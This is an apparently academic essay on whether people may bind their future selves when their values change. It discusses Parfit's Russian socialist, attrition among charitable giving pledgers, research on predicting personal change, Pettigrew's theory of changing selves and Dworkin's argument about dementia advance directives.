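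Parfit's argument applies to her just as it does to the socialist's wife. Her husband is of sound mind, his links with his youth have weakened to the same degree, and he once saw the lost convictions as the centre of his life. She may even miss the man he was. If the socialist's wife must keep her promise because the young man has gone, this wife must keep hers too, but almost everyone would tell her to sign.

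A defender of Parfit could say that her promise has some force, but the harm to the tenants overrides it. On this view, both young men have authority over their later selves, and the bigot's wife has a stronger reason to disregard it. The two cases alone don't rule this out, so it helps to consider a case in which nobody gets hurt.

A young man who loves opera might use the same document and the same promise to arrange for his inheritance to go to an opera house. By middle age he cares much more about botany and wants to give the money to a botanical garden. Both causes are respectable, and neither institution has heard of the plan. If the young man had authority over his later self, his wife ought to insist on the opera house. She might feel some loyalty to his old enthusiasm and remind him of it, but it is hard to believe that she should stop him from giving his own money to the garden.

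The socialist's case feels different because giving land to poor peasants seems morally important. If his wife refuses for that reason, she is acting on a moral judgement about who should have the land. She could make the same judgement if she had promised nothing, or if her husband had never been a socialist. Parfit's added word "corrupted" obscures this because it implies both that the older man has changed and that he has changed for the worse. The theory of successive selves bears only on whether he has changed.

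### What the peasants can claim

Perhaps the wife should refuse for the peasants' sake. They may have heard about the document and relied on it, for example by turning down work elsewhere or draining fields they expected to own. Revoking it would then harm them. They may also have a claim in justice, if their families have worked the land for generations while others took most of what it produced.

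The older man cannot dismiss either claim by saying that he now has different values. But neither claim depends on the young man having authority over him. A claim in justice would hold equally against an heir who had been a cynic from childhood. And a claim based on reliance belongs to the peasants, who could give it up if, say, they would rather have money.

The heir might therefore have done better to promise the land to the peasants themselves. The waiver rule would then have given them the power to release him, and losing his ideals would not have freed him. Such promises are common, and we generally expect people to keep them even after their enthusiasm has gone.

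The idea of successive selves would weaken this arrangement. In 1973 Parfit asked whether a later self "starts with a clean slate" when someone who made a promise has changed a great deal, and he thought his view of identity supported answering yes. If so, the change that is supposed to keep the wife's promise in force would also weaken the heir's own obligation to the peasants, and the more he had changed, the weaker it would be.

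Beck concludes that in Parfit's world nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. That goes too far, because Parfit says only that weaker links make it plausible to think an obligation has weakened. Still, a young idealist who wants to commit himself to other people should hope that he will still be the same person when he inherits the land.

### The power to change one's mind

The waiver rule lets the person as he is now decide, and contract theory offers a reason why it should. The legal scholar Aditi Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018), argues that the power to revise one's commitments is part of moral agency. Most theorists of promising say that making promises increases our autonomy, because it lets us decide some of what we owe to one another. Bagchi agrees but thinks they have overlooked that a promise someone makes because of her values can still restrict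 her after those values change.

Bagchi argues that we form our values with incomplete information and imperfect reasoning, so some of them are probably mistaken, and anyone who wants to act for the right reasons has to keep reconsidering them. She also thinks that a moral agent must be able to produce new reasons. Otherwise we would merely be carrying around ideas about the good life that an earlier self had worked out. The person as she is now must therefore endorse her earlier reasons for them to count.

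Bagchi is replying to Dori Kimel, a contract theorist who argued that promises burden later choices less than they seem to. Kimel pointed out that people can hedge their promises, and that those who receive promises sometimes have a duty to release those who made them. Bagchi answers that the earlier self decides whether to hedge, and may see no need to. She adds that the duty to release mostly covers changes in the world, and does little for someone who has changed her own mind. The young Russian is an extreme case of the first problem, because he foresees his later doubt and drafts the arrangement to defeat it.

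Bagchi, unlike Parfit, assumes that the person who makes a promise is the same person who must later keep it. She compares asking whether a parking garage attendant has brought somebody else's car with asking whether the car is in the condition in which its owner left it, and she is interested in the second question. For Parfit, a great enough change in the husband may be a reason to deny him the power of release, whereas Bagchi thinks that is when he needs it.

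Bagchi accepts that promises bind, and she says that we may not renounce commitments to others when doing so would harm them, so peasants who had relied on the document would still have a claim. She thinks it can be reasonable to prize either constancy or growth, and so she wants the law to avoid taking sides. American courts usually award damages for a broken contract instead of ordering someone to perform it, and they will not let people sell themselves into slavery. Bagchi suggests that such limits, which critics may call paternalistic, are easier to justify as protection of a later self against a former one.

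Bagchi's account covers the older Russian even if he changed his mind carelessly, because she counts careless changes of mind as exercises of practical reason along with careful ones. This may seem too generous. People often lose their ideals when those ideals become expensive, and a landowner who starts to value private property in the week he inherits may not have thought very hard about it. But Bagchi also observes that people sometimes make their original commitments carelessly. That seems fair, since nobody asked the young man to prove that he had thought hard about socialism before he signed. If greed has distorted the older man's judgement by his own standards, his wife can object to that directly, as she could if he were drunk.

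Someone might also object that binding oneself is an exercise of agency too, and that the young man loses this agency if his later self can always undo the result. But he has several other ways to act on his ideals. He can give away what he already owns, which his older self cannot take back, and he can make promises to the peasants. He can also ask his wife to wait a year before agreeing to any change and to make him explain his reasons, so that she has time to find out whether he is ill, frightened or under pressure from his relatives. But if after that year he is healthy, well informed and still no longer a socialist, her promise to the young man gives her no good reason to keep refusing.

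## Giving pledges: do ideals fade, and can people foresee it?

The young Russian knew his ideals might fade, but he couldn't tell how likely that was. People today who pledge to give to charity for the rest of their working lives are in a similar position, but there are enough of them that we can count how many stop.

### A promise that anyone can withdraw

Giving What We Can is an organisation within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. In its *Pledge to give*, members promise to give at least 10% of their income, until they retire, to whichever organisations can best use it to improve other people's lives. About 1,100 people took this pledge in 2025, and the organisation's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) puts the total at 10,000.

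The pledge covers future income, much as the Russian's document covered a future inheritance, but it is far easier to escape. It has no legal force, and the organisation describes it as "enforced solely by your own conscience". According to Giving What We Can's *Is a giving pledge legally binding?*, members who can no longer keep the pledge can revoke it and rejoin later. Elster would regard a private vow like this as a mere resolution. Making the vow public adds a small penalty, like the sarcastic comments Elster's smoker would face, though a pledger can stop giving without telling anyone.

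Donors who want something firmer can give money away at once or pay it into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes ownership of the money immediately and lets the donor recommend later where it should go. Savoie (2018), in *Empirical data on value drift*, compared such a fund with an ordinary savings account whose owner intends to donate the money later. The two are about equally good if people rarely drift from their ideals. If people often do, the savings may be spent on something else, whereas it is very hard to use money in the fund for anything except a registered charity.

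### How many people keep giving

Savoie also informally counted 38 acquaintances in the movement. Sixteen had been giving about half their income, or doing something equivalent, and 22 had been giving about a tenth. Savoie judged that nine of the 16 and eight of the 22 were still at roughly the same level five years later. Switching to another cause did not count as drift. Savoie had talked to many of them about drift, and most had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

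These figures come from one person's impressions of a small number of friends. Even with a random sample of 38, this result would be compatible with a true drift rate of about 40% to 70%. Someone who went from giving half to giving a tenth would also count as having drifted, although a tenth is all the pledge requires. *More empirical data on 'value drift'*, a later round-up, reports lower drop-out rates among more engaged people. It also warns against projecting early losses forward, because newcomers are much more likely to leave in the next year than people who have been involved for ten years.

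Giving What We Can's records cover far more people. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that only about 30% of people who took the 10% pledge were recording donations on its platform five years later. Pledgers don't have to record what they give, so more than 30% may still be giving. One commenter on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023) had kept the pledge for ten years while barely reporting anything. But when the organisation surveyed pledgers who didn't record donations, Whitfield found no meaningful sign that most of them were still giving. Those who do record donations may also be giving less than 10%.

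The organisation has revised its estimates more than once. Its evaluation for 2020–2022 found that an average pledger's donations held steady or grew over time. Whitfield, using new data and a different method, found that they fell, mostly because fewer people kept recording significant donations. *GWWC's 2025 Impact Evaluation Executive Summary* reports that pledgers drop out faster still, but that those who stay give more over time. People who take a trial pledge before the 10% pledge are much more likely to stay than the average pledger.

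We can't tell from these records why people stop. A man who no longer records donations may have changed his values and decided that strangers have no claim on his money. Or his values may be the same, and he may have stopped because he keeps spending the money on holidays, lost his job, or concluded that he can do more good by taking a badly paid job at a charity than by donating.

In the *EA Survey 2018 Series*, respondents earning more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep the pledge than those earning under $30,000, while neither age nor the date of pledging made a detectable difference. This fits financial hardship better than fading ideals as an explanation for broken pledges. However, people who have lost interest in effective altruism seldom fill in surveys about it, so the survey probably missed many whose values had changed.

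### Politics and age

Studies of political opinion come closer to measuring values, and some follow people for decades. Johnathan Peterson, Kevin Smith and John Hibbing used an American study that first surveyed high-school students and their parents in 1965, then surveyed them again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when the former students were about fifty. Gayman (2019), in *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, reports that 935 participants remained at the end and that three-quarters were politically stable. Four-fifths of those who changed moved in a conservative direction, so about one person in five moved right and one in twenty moved left.

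Other researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the General Social Survey. *There Are Two Americas, and Age Is the Divider* finds, in data from 1974 to 2018, that Americans describe themselves as more conservative as they age. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2008), the sociologist Nicholas Danigelis found that their attitudes become more liberal. Both results could be right. A person may become more liberal on most questions and still start identifying as conservative if the country moves left faster than they do.

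A young socialist will probably keep roughly the same politics, with perhaps a one in five chance of moving right. But he could vote the same way all his life and still lose interest in giving up his land.

The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who had made a more demanding commitment. In 1964, the Freedom Summer project took volunteers, many of them students, to Mississippi for the dangerous work of registering black voters. In *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam compared 212 people who went with 118 who applied but did not go. Their applications showed that the two groups had been similar in many ways beforehand, and both had already been politically active. McAdam used questionnaires to learn about their later lives.

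The volunteers remained more active than the no-shows over the long term, and those who stayed in touch with other volunteers were the most active. The volunteers also earned less and divorced more often than the no-shows. McAdam calls them, for the most part, "unrepentant leftists" in his book *Freedom Summer*, which Milan quotes in *Personal costs of activism*.

Nobody assigned people to Mississippi at random, so the volunteers may have differed from the no-shows in ways that also affected their later lives. McAdam tried to allow for this by including earlier membership of organisations in a regression. According to *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, taking part still had by far the largest significant coefficient, although a coefficient's size depends partly on the variable's units.

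McAdam thought the volunteers had been hardly more committed than the no-shows but had closer ties to the project. In another passage, quoted by Milan in *Activism and social linkages*, he writes that attitudes dispose people to act and social structures enable them to do so. If he is right, people can become less active without changing their values, because their friends have moved away or their organisation has closed. The same may be true of some pledgers who stop giving.

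### Whether people can predict their own change

A person can deliberately guard against losing an ideal only if he thinks he might lose it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued in *The End of History Illusion* that people of all ages expect to change less than they will. Their six studies included more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a television programme's website.

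In the study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Some then predicted how they would rate the same values in ten years, and others reported how they would have rated them ten years earlier. The researchers compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as the change that people of thirty expected by forty and the change that people of forty remembered since thirty. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

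Another study, of 170 people, tried to measure the mistake in money. One group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. The other group would pay only $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that was their favourite ten years ago. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the second group knew things the first could not, such as whether the band's later albums were any good.

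Jarrett's more serious objection was that people might remember more change than had occurred. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this for personality. They used a separate study of 3,808 Americans who had completed a personality questionnaire twice, about ten years apart. On a measure of agreement where a higher number means less change, actual change came to 0.52, remembered change to 0.51 and predicted change to 0.65. So people seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the separate study used a different questionnaire from their own, and they had no such check for values.

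Another problem is that Quoidbach and colleagues recorded only the size of a change, not its direction. Suppose a woman knows that her concern for security will shift by two points but has no idea whether it will rise or fall. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, so they would have counted her as underestimating the change. To deal with this, they asked 1,163 other people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The gap remained, although this question was not about values in particular.

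Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, compared how much people expected to change with how much they did. They followed 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and measured values as well as personality. On average, the students underestimated how much their ratings would change, by 0.72 standard deviations across all the measures. Some of that gap must be noise, because people who fill in a questionnaire twice give somewhat different answers even when they haven't changed. On one of the personality scales, answers given two weeks apart correlated at only about 0.8. This noise inflates measured change more than predicted change, since people give their predictions in the same sitting as their current ratings.

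The students also expected more improvement than they got. This second result is harder to attribute to noise, which should push as many ratings up as down. In the first study, students whose personality ratings fell over the year had predicted a rise of nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings dropped by about 12. "Improvement" is a crude term for values, since it mostly meant rating them as more important. Still, the young Russian looks unusual in expecting to become worse by his own standards.

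People can underestimate change on average even when most of them don't. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, examined 2,390 American adults who had predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives about a decade later. Satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points on a scale of 0 to 10, more than the predicted 0.82, as the illusion would suggest. Yet only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Life satisfaction isn't a value, however, and someone may predict it well without knowing what she will come to care about.

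*Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study, concerns people in general. It compared 887 Americans' estimates of how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90 with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents thought personality changed less than health, income or self-esteem, but in the surveys it changed about as much as many of these things. The importance of religion, perhaps the closest to a value of the 32 characteristics compared on a common scale, had the smallest total change. These were population averages, so believers who lost their faith could have cancelled out converts.

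Many people probably underestimate how much they will change, but we know much less about whether they can foresee losing a particular ideal. The example of Savoie's confident friends suggests that some cannot, and people like them will see little need to protect their ideals. A trial pledge would give them better evidence by showing whether they kept giving once it cost them something.

### Which device suits which reason for stopping

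Automatic payments on payday suit someone who believes in giving but tends to spend the money first. Once they are set up, she keeps giving unless she decides to stop. A public pledge and friends who also give may help in the same way. She can still cancel the payments if she changes her mind, so they protect her from weakness without tying her to values she has given up.

A giving pledge should be easy to leave in times of hardship. A pledge of 10% of income already shrinks when income does, and Giving What We Can lets people leave when even a tenth is too much. A donor should not make an irrevocable gift with savings she may need if she falls ill, because she cannot get the money back.

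A donor who expects to learn more about where money does good can give to a donor-advised fund instead of one named charity, then use what she learns to choose a charity later. The fund still limits her, since she may conclude that the best use of the money is something other than a registered charity.

If she fears a change of values, the most reliable protection is to give away money she already has, as the young Russian could have done. A donor-advised fund protects her only partly, because a later self who no longer cares about poverty could send the money to an opera house. A contract binding her to give away part of her salary at fifty would be harder to defend, for the same reasons that the Russian's document is.

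Giving now also has a drawback, because she might find a better use for the money later. Suppose she thinks there is a probability *p* that she will still want to give her savings away in five years. By her present standards, waiting is worthwhile only if each pound would do more than 1/*p* times as much good then as now. If *p* is 0.3, roughly the share of pledgers still recording donations after five years, each pound would have to do more than three times as much good. Her own *p* may well be higher, since many pledgers probably stopped for reasons that would not affect money she had already set aside.

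## A boy and a prospective parent: how much weight foreseen values deserve

Mark is eleven and thinks girls are disgusting. He has noticed that slightly older boys suddenly start seeking out girls' company, and he is precocious enough to expect that he will do the same. Verbeek contrasts Mark with Ulysses outside the bar, who also expects to want something later that he does not want now. We can ask whether Mark should resolve now to avoid girls for the rest of his life.

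Verbeek thinks Mark should make no decision at all. Ulysses suspects that he will misjudge the merits of beer and dinner once his friends start calling, but Mark has no such reason to distrust his judgement at sixteen. He expects his values to change, but he doesn't expect to reason any worse. Verbeek adds that what is good for a boy of eleven is not always good for a boy of sixteen.

That last remark may explain why the case seems so easy. Mark avoids girls because he dislikes their company, and once he enjoys it he will have no reason to avoid them. Perhaps his underlying preference, to be with people he likes, never changes. Pettigrew (2021) discusses this kind of explanation in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*. Someone who chooses roller coasters at twenty and vintage steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along.

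Suppose Mark is also a vegetarian, and has noticed that his older brothers all gave up vegetarianism at about fifteen. He may still reason perfectly well at that age. But telling him that he will enjoy bacon by then doesn't answer his objection, which is about what happens to pigs. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) explains that some attitudes are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that we want a thing only if we will still want it when we get it. Ideals typically are not conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future, even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then. Mark's vegetarianism is an ideal of this kind, whereas his dislike of girls is conditional on its own persistence.

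### Waiting, deciding and using a device

Verbeek sorts cases of foreseen change by what the person should do about them. Someone like Mark, who expects to judge well when the time comes, needs no commitment. Someone who expects clouded judgement should decide now and stick to the decision. Someone who expects to be unable to act on his best reasons, or on his earlier decision, should use an external device such as Ulysses' ropes. In a later essay in *Reasons and Intentions*, Verbeek (2008) calls such devices external commitments and regards them as second best because they are often burdensome.

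This sorting depends on how well people will judge and whether they will be able to act on their judgement. It has no separate category for the vegetarian boy, who expects to judge competently but from values he now thinks are wrong. Read literally, it puts him in the same group as Mark, so he should wait. That may be good advice, but it needs an argument, because the boy believes that animals will suffer if he waits.

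### The earlier self as the better judge

It is puzzling that a decision can give anyone a reason. When Ulysses decides to go home, he is supposed to gain a reason, though nothing about his home or the bar has changed. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Govert den Hartogh's solution in *The authority of intention* (2004), which Verbeek sets out, is to treat a decision as an exercise of authority by the earlier self over the later one. Den Hartogh then asks what kind of authority this could be.

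Den Hartogh recognises two kinds of rational authority. If a traffic warden waves every car to the right, drivers have a reason to keep right because each now expects the others to do so, though the left would have done just as well. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics, the patient has a reason to take them because the doctor is better placed to judge what he needs. Den Hartogh thinks a decision about one's own future can have only this second kind, epistemic authority. On his view, the decision binds the later self only while there is reason to think the earlier self was the better judge.

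This would explain why Ulysses should not reopen the question outside the bar, just as a sensible patient does not reconsider his prescription every morning. It also explains why his earlier decision loses its force, and he may reconsider, if he learns something that would have changed it or if he can be fairly sure that he will not make a last-minute mistake.

Verbeek accepts this account of Ulysses but thinks that some decisions have more than epistemic authority. He gives the example of a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. It lands tails. The mother was no better a judge of her children's merits before the toss than she is now, yet fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane.

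The example seems to show that decisions can create new reasons. But the reason here is fairness to Jane, so it resembles the claims that peasants might have against the Russian heir. The example does not show that an earlier self has authority over a later self when the earlier self was no better a judge and nobody else has a claim.

Epistemic authority works very well as a reason to bind oneself against lost reason. In the birthday example, the man at forty is a better judge of the gift than he is when drunk at fifty, and at fifty he will agree once he is sober. Epistemic authority is harder to apply to a change of values. A doctor may know far more than a patient about an infection without knowing better whether a longer life is worth the side effects of treatment. If the man at fifty is sober and has stopped believing in animal rights, his earlier self had epistemic authority only if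 he was better placed to see how much animals matter.

He might have been the better judge at forty, since he may spend the next decade working for a meat company, where doubts about the business are bad for his career. But he might equally spend it reading and arguing about animals, and realise that he took up the cause at forty to please a girlfriend. Then his later self would be the better judge, as Mark will surely be a better judge of girls at sixteen. If ultimate concerns cannot be better or worse founded at all, neither self has epistemic authority over the other.

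Spohn argues that the standard models of decision theory lack the information we need here. They represent a series of choices as a tree, with the person's probabilities and preferences at each choice. Spohn describes two situations with the same tree. In each, someone can either protect a present preference or accept an even chance that it will reverse.

In one of Spohn's examples, a man has been looking at a travel agency's beautiful brochure late in the evening and wants to book a trip for €3,000. He can decide now to book it in the morning, or he can sleep on it and see whether his excitement lasts. In the other, he is about to walk down a street full of souvenir sellers and does not want to buy anything. He can ignore them, or he can listen and risk being persuaded. Many people would sleep on the trip but ignore the sellers, although the numbers are the same in both cases. Spohn explains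 this difference by saying that people regard some later positions as better for making a decision and others as worse. He does not think there has to be an objective answer, since someone might have learned to trust his rare moments of excitement. He also says that adding this judgement to the formal models would be much harder than pointing out that they lack it.

### When the choice changes the values

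Pettigrew imagines a man deciding whether to adopt a child. The man has a close group of friends and spends much of his free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and at present he prefers this to life as a parent. But he knows that if he adopts, he will come to love the child and prefer being a parent. Unlike Mark, whose values will change whatever he does, he can't wait and see, because whether his values change depends on what he chooses.

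The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such experiences transformative and thinks they raise a further problem. In her view, a person cannot know what being a parent would be like for him until he becomes one. He cannot imagine it accurately, and statistics about other parents are too coarse to predict how he would find it. He therefore cannot put a value on becoming a parent, as he would need to do to compare his options in the usual way. Paul suggests that he ask instead whether he wants to discover what being a parent is like and who he would become.

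She may be too pessimistic about what he can learn from others. People who have never broken a leg know that it would be bad, and a prospective parent can talk to parents who used to live much as he does now. But even with a perfect description of life as a parent, he would still have to decide whether to judge that life by his current values or by the ones he would acquire.

The prospective parent could ask which set of values he would prefer to have. Pettigrew points out that this preference is likely to change too, since a devoted parent is usually glad to be one. He proposes thinking of a person as a group of successive selves. The present self decides for the whole group, using a weighted average of the values that the past, present and future selves place on each outcome.

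*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew's post on the blog Open for Debate, gives moral reasons for considering the values of past and future selves. Future selves count because the decision affects them. Past selves count if they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. The present self may give its own values somewhat more weight, but these duties to other selves do not fix the weights exactly. It can therefore be rational to adopt a child without currently wanting one, much as it can be rational to vote against one's own narrow interests for the sake of other people.

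Thinking of people in this way makes self-binding harder to justify. Many theorists hold that removing an option reduces a person's autonomy, particularly if he would have chosen it. If autonomy belongs to each self, binding a later self reduces that self's autonomy, but if it belongs to the whole person, he may still be directing his own life in a way he will largely endorse. Pettigrew calls this the binding problem and leaves it unsolved.

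In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) sides more firmly with the later self. She argues that present and future selves are equally entitled to act on their own principles, and that the present self has more power only because it comes first. She therefore gives the later self a "right to an open present", adapting Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get an education that would let her later self do something else. Viganò does not ask people to keep every option open, so the birthday donor could still give money away now, as long as he left his later self enough to live on.

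Bykvist's work suggests an objection to averaging, although it predates Pettigrew's book on the subject. Bykvist asks which of several possible lives would be best for a person whose preferences depend on which life he leads, and he sets aside changes over time. Suppose that if the prospective parent stays childless, he will rate both the childless life and the parent's life at −20, and that if he adopts, he will rate both at 20. Averaging the two selves' ratings with equal weights gives each life zero, even though he would hate the childless life and love the parent's life.

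Bykvist concludes that each possible self should have a say only about the life it leads, so we should compare how the parent would feel about being a parent with how the childless man would feel about being childless. This seems the right way to judge which life would be better for him, at least if the two selves are equally well informed, rational and autonomous, as Bykvist assumes. It need not settle what he should choose, because he also cares about the people at the evening club, and their loss is not a loss in his own well-being. Pettigrew could also reply that the weights need not be equal.

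### An illustration with a gift

The numbers in this example are invented. A man can bind himself now to make a gift in ten years. We assume that his values will certainly change, that he will keep the money if he is free to, and that the binding will work.

| | Make the gift | Keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| Worth by his present values | 10 | 0 |
| Worth by his later values | 0 | 8 |

Let *p* be the probability that the later view is sounder. If he binds himself, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*), because the gift is worth 10 if his present view is sounder and nothing otherwise. If he leaves himself free, the expected value is 8*p*. Binding is better when 10(1 − *p*) > 8*p*, or when *p* is below 10/18 (about 0.56). At *p* = 0.5, the expected value is 5 if he binds himself and 4 if he doesn't. At *p* = 0.7, it is 3 if he binds himself and 5.6 if he doesn't.

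The same arithmetic applies if *p* is replaced by *w*, the weight he gives to his later self's values in an average of the kind Pettigrew proposes, with 1 − *w* going to his present values. Binding is again the better choice when *w* is below about 0.56. But unlike *p*, which measures how reliable he expects his later view to be, *w* measures how much he cares about his later self.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose he expects his later values to come from flattery and easy living, so he sets *p* at 0.1. He also thinks he owes a good deal to the man who will have to live with the result, so he sets *w* at 0.6. By reliability, binding scores 9 and staying free scores 0.8, but by concern, binding scores 4 and staying free scores 4.8. Another man might expect to grow wiser and set *p* at 0.8, yet care so little about himself in ten years that he sets *w* at 0.2. He should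 leave himself free if he goes by reliability and bind himself if he goes by concern.

Confusing the two leads to bad arguments. The later man must live with the result, which is a reason to care about him but not evidence that he is right about animals. And whether he can pay his rent matters just as much if he is wrong about them. Which number is relevant depends on what is at stake. If the gift matters because of what it does for animals, the man should mainly ask whether his later view of animals is likely to be sounder. If it only affects how he will enjoy his own money, *w* seems more relevant. If he thinks that no ultimate values are sounder than others, he cannot use *p* at all.

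Both calculations also assume that the 10 and the 8 are on the same scale. If we double every number on the later scale, keeping the money is worth 16 and making the gift is still worth nothing. The later man would make all the same choices as before, so we cannot tell from his choices which scale is correct. But with the doubled numbers, binding is better only when *p* or *w* is below 10/26, or about 0.38. At 0.5, binding is worth 5 and not binding is worth 8.

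Bykvist defends comparisons between selves by noting that we make similar ones all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how strongly each self prefers something to a thing it is indifferent about. But he acknowledges that this assumes we can compare the strength of preferences between selves. Strength of preference may also be the wrong thing to compare for *p*. There, the numbers should measure how much would be at stake if each view were correct, and a fanatic's cause does not become more important because he feels strongly about it.

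### Whether to defer to foreseen values

To use *p*, the man needs a way to estimate it. He might begin with the fact that people who sincerely change their ideals think the new ones are better founded. If they thought the old ones were better founded, they would not really have given them up. (A change of taste is different, since Mark at sixteen need not think he was mistaken at eleven.) So a person who foresees losing an ideal also foresees thinking he was wrong to hold it, and he may wonder whether to start doubting it now.

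People should often adopt the factual beliefs they expect to hold later. If you know that tomorrow's test results will rightly convince you that you have a disease, you should believe it today. But this is reasonable only if you expect to learn something. Spohn describes a traveller whose train leaves at either eight or eleven. The traveller knows that by morning he may have forgotten one time and be certain of the other. He should not trust that certainty in advance, and would do better to write both times down tonight.

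Verbeek mentions a similar puzzle in a note. If preferences are something like beliefs about value, then Ulysses believes that going home is better and that he will later think the opposite. Verbeek says this seems paradoxical and leaves it for another occasion. But there is nothing odd about expecting to make a mistake. Ulysses's position would be much less stable if he thought that home was better and also that he would later have good reasons to think it was not.

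The later self's confidence is weak evidence that its values have improved, because people also feel confident when their values have got worse. Parfit's young Russian calls his later self corrupted, but the older man could just as easily call the younger one naive. Pettigrew describes a recruit who values independence but joins the police, knowing that officers usually become more conformist. Once he has adjusted, he may well approve of his new outlook, but he would probably have come to approve of whatever outlook his colleagues had.

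Pettigrew gives a clearer example of the same problem, in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get a man to adopt a child, although he was firmly against it. He comes to love the child, and when he learns of the government's methods, he says he is glad it used them. As with a psychiatric patient who is grateful for forced treatment, his gratitude proves little if the adoption itself gave him the values he now judges by.

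A better guide to *p* is what the person expects to cause the change. If he expects experience or argument to change his mind, he expects to have reasons that he would probably accept now if he knew them, so he should already be less sure of his ideals. He need not give them up, because he does not yet know those reasons. If he expects to change because his ideals will become expensive or unpopular, he has much less reason to defer to his later values.

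But he should ask the same question about the values he has now. A student who is a socialist because all his friends are, and who expects to become a conservative once he lives among landowners, has no obvious reason to trust either view more than the other. If he sets *p* at 0.5, binding scores 5 in the illustration and not binding scores 4. That lead disappears if the numbers on the later scale are only a third larger.

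## Margo: the then-self and the now-self in dementia

Unlike the Russian heir, who can still explain what he saw in socialism, a person with dementia may no longer understand what she used to value, although she still enjoys her days and cares about the people around her. If she wrote an advance directive before losing that understanding, her relatives and doctors may have to choose between its instructions and what she seems to want now. We can call the person who wrote the directive the then-self and the person she is today the now-self.

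The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met as a medical student. Carter (2022) relates in *Advance Directives* that Margo painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in what looked like random order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik had not expected much of such a life, but he called her "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had ever known.

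Firlik observed Margo himself, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin invented her directive. In his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had once signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Should her doctors now let her die of something they could easily cure?

*Well-Being, Time, and Dementia* (Hawkins, 2014) describes an imaginary patient, Rupina, in more detail. Rupina's directive refuses treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she gets Alzheimer's. She wrote it because she disliked the thought of ending her life with dementia, not just to avoid distress, since she knew that the disease progresses slowly and that some patients are content. She is now in the middle stage, enjoys most of her days, still cares about many things and has told her carers that she is afraid of dying. Then she catches pneumonia, which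 antibiotics would probably cure. Hawkins stresses that many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious, so Rupina is luckier than most.

### Dworkin's argument from autonomy

Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already argued that such a directive keeps its force. He asks why we let people make decisions that are bad for them. On what he calls the evidentiary view, we do so because people usually know their own interests best. He rejects this view because we also let people do things that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking. He prefers the integrity view, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions.

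On Dworkin's view, the right to autonomy depends on a general ability to shape one's life by seeing particular decisions as part of the whole. A patient with serious dementia has lost this ability, so Dworkin thinks she has no right to have her new decisions respected for the sake of autonomy, though she still has a right to good care. A woman who can't manage her investments may still have the ability, and one who states every wish firmly may lack it if she contradicts herself from day to day.

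The then-self had this ability, and any years with dementia are part of the life she was shaping. Dworkin uses the term "precedent autonomy" for her right to decide about those years in advance. To show why the now-self cannot overrule her, he imagines a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions. The man signs a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it, much as Ulysses asked his crew to tie him to the mast.

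Suppose that when the man needs blood, he is of sound mind but finds that he wants to live, and pleads for it. Dworkin thinks the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled the next day. Now suppose that an accident has deranged him and he demands blood in that state. If he would be appalled on recovering his senses, Dworkin thinks the doctors should refuse. The man wants blood in both versions and will regret it in both, but only in the first can he still exercise his autonomy by changing his mind. Applied to Margo, the argument runs as follows:

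1. A competent person has a right to decide how others will treat her if she develops dementia.
2. Her decision stands unless she changes her mind while she is still in charge of her own life.
3. Margo made such a decision and did not change her mind in time.
4. Her present wish to live does not count as changing her mind in the relevant sense.
5. So respect for her autonomy requires her doctors to withhold treatment.

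The two versions of the Jehovah's Witness case show that future regret is not enough to justify ignoring a plea, but it may still matter. Perhaps doctors may refuse the deranged man's plea only because he is deranged and would also have to live with a decision he abhors. Margo will never recover enough to be appalled that her doctors saved her, so the comparison doesn't give step 4 enough support.

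Dworkin also suggests that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices break radically with her earlier values. If such a break were enough, the middle-aged Russian and any healthy religious convert would also count as having lost that capacity. Margo's doctors would need evidence that she can no longer think about the direction of her life, not just that she now wants something else.

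Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the directive is still in force. Dworkin admits that doctors may find it inhumane to refuse someone who pleads for her life, and that they may have good reasons to treat her. He insists only that treating her would violate her autonomy. The waiver rule has a similar limit. Someone who is not of sound mind may be unable to release others from a promise, but it doesn't follow that those others must keep it whatever the consequences.

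### The argument from her interests

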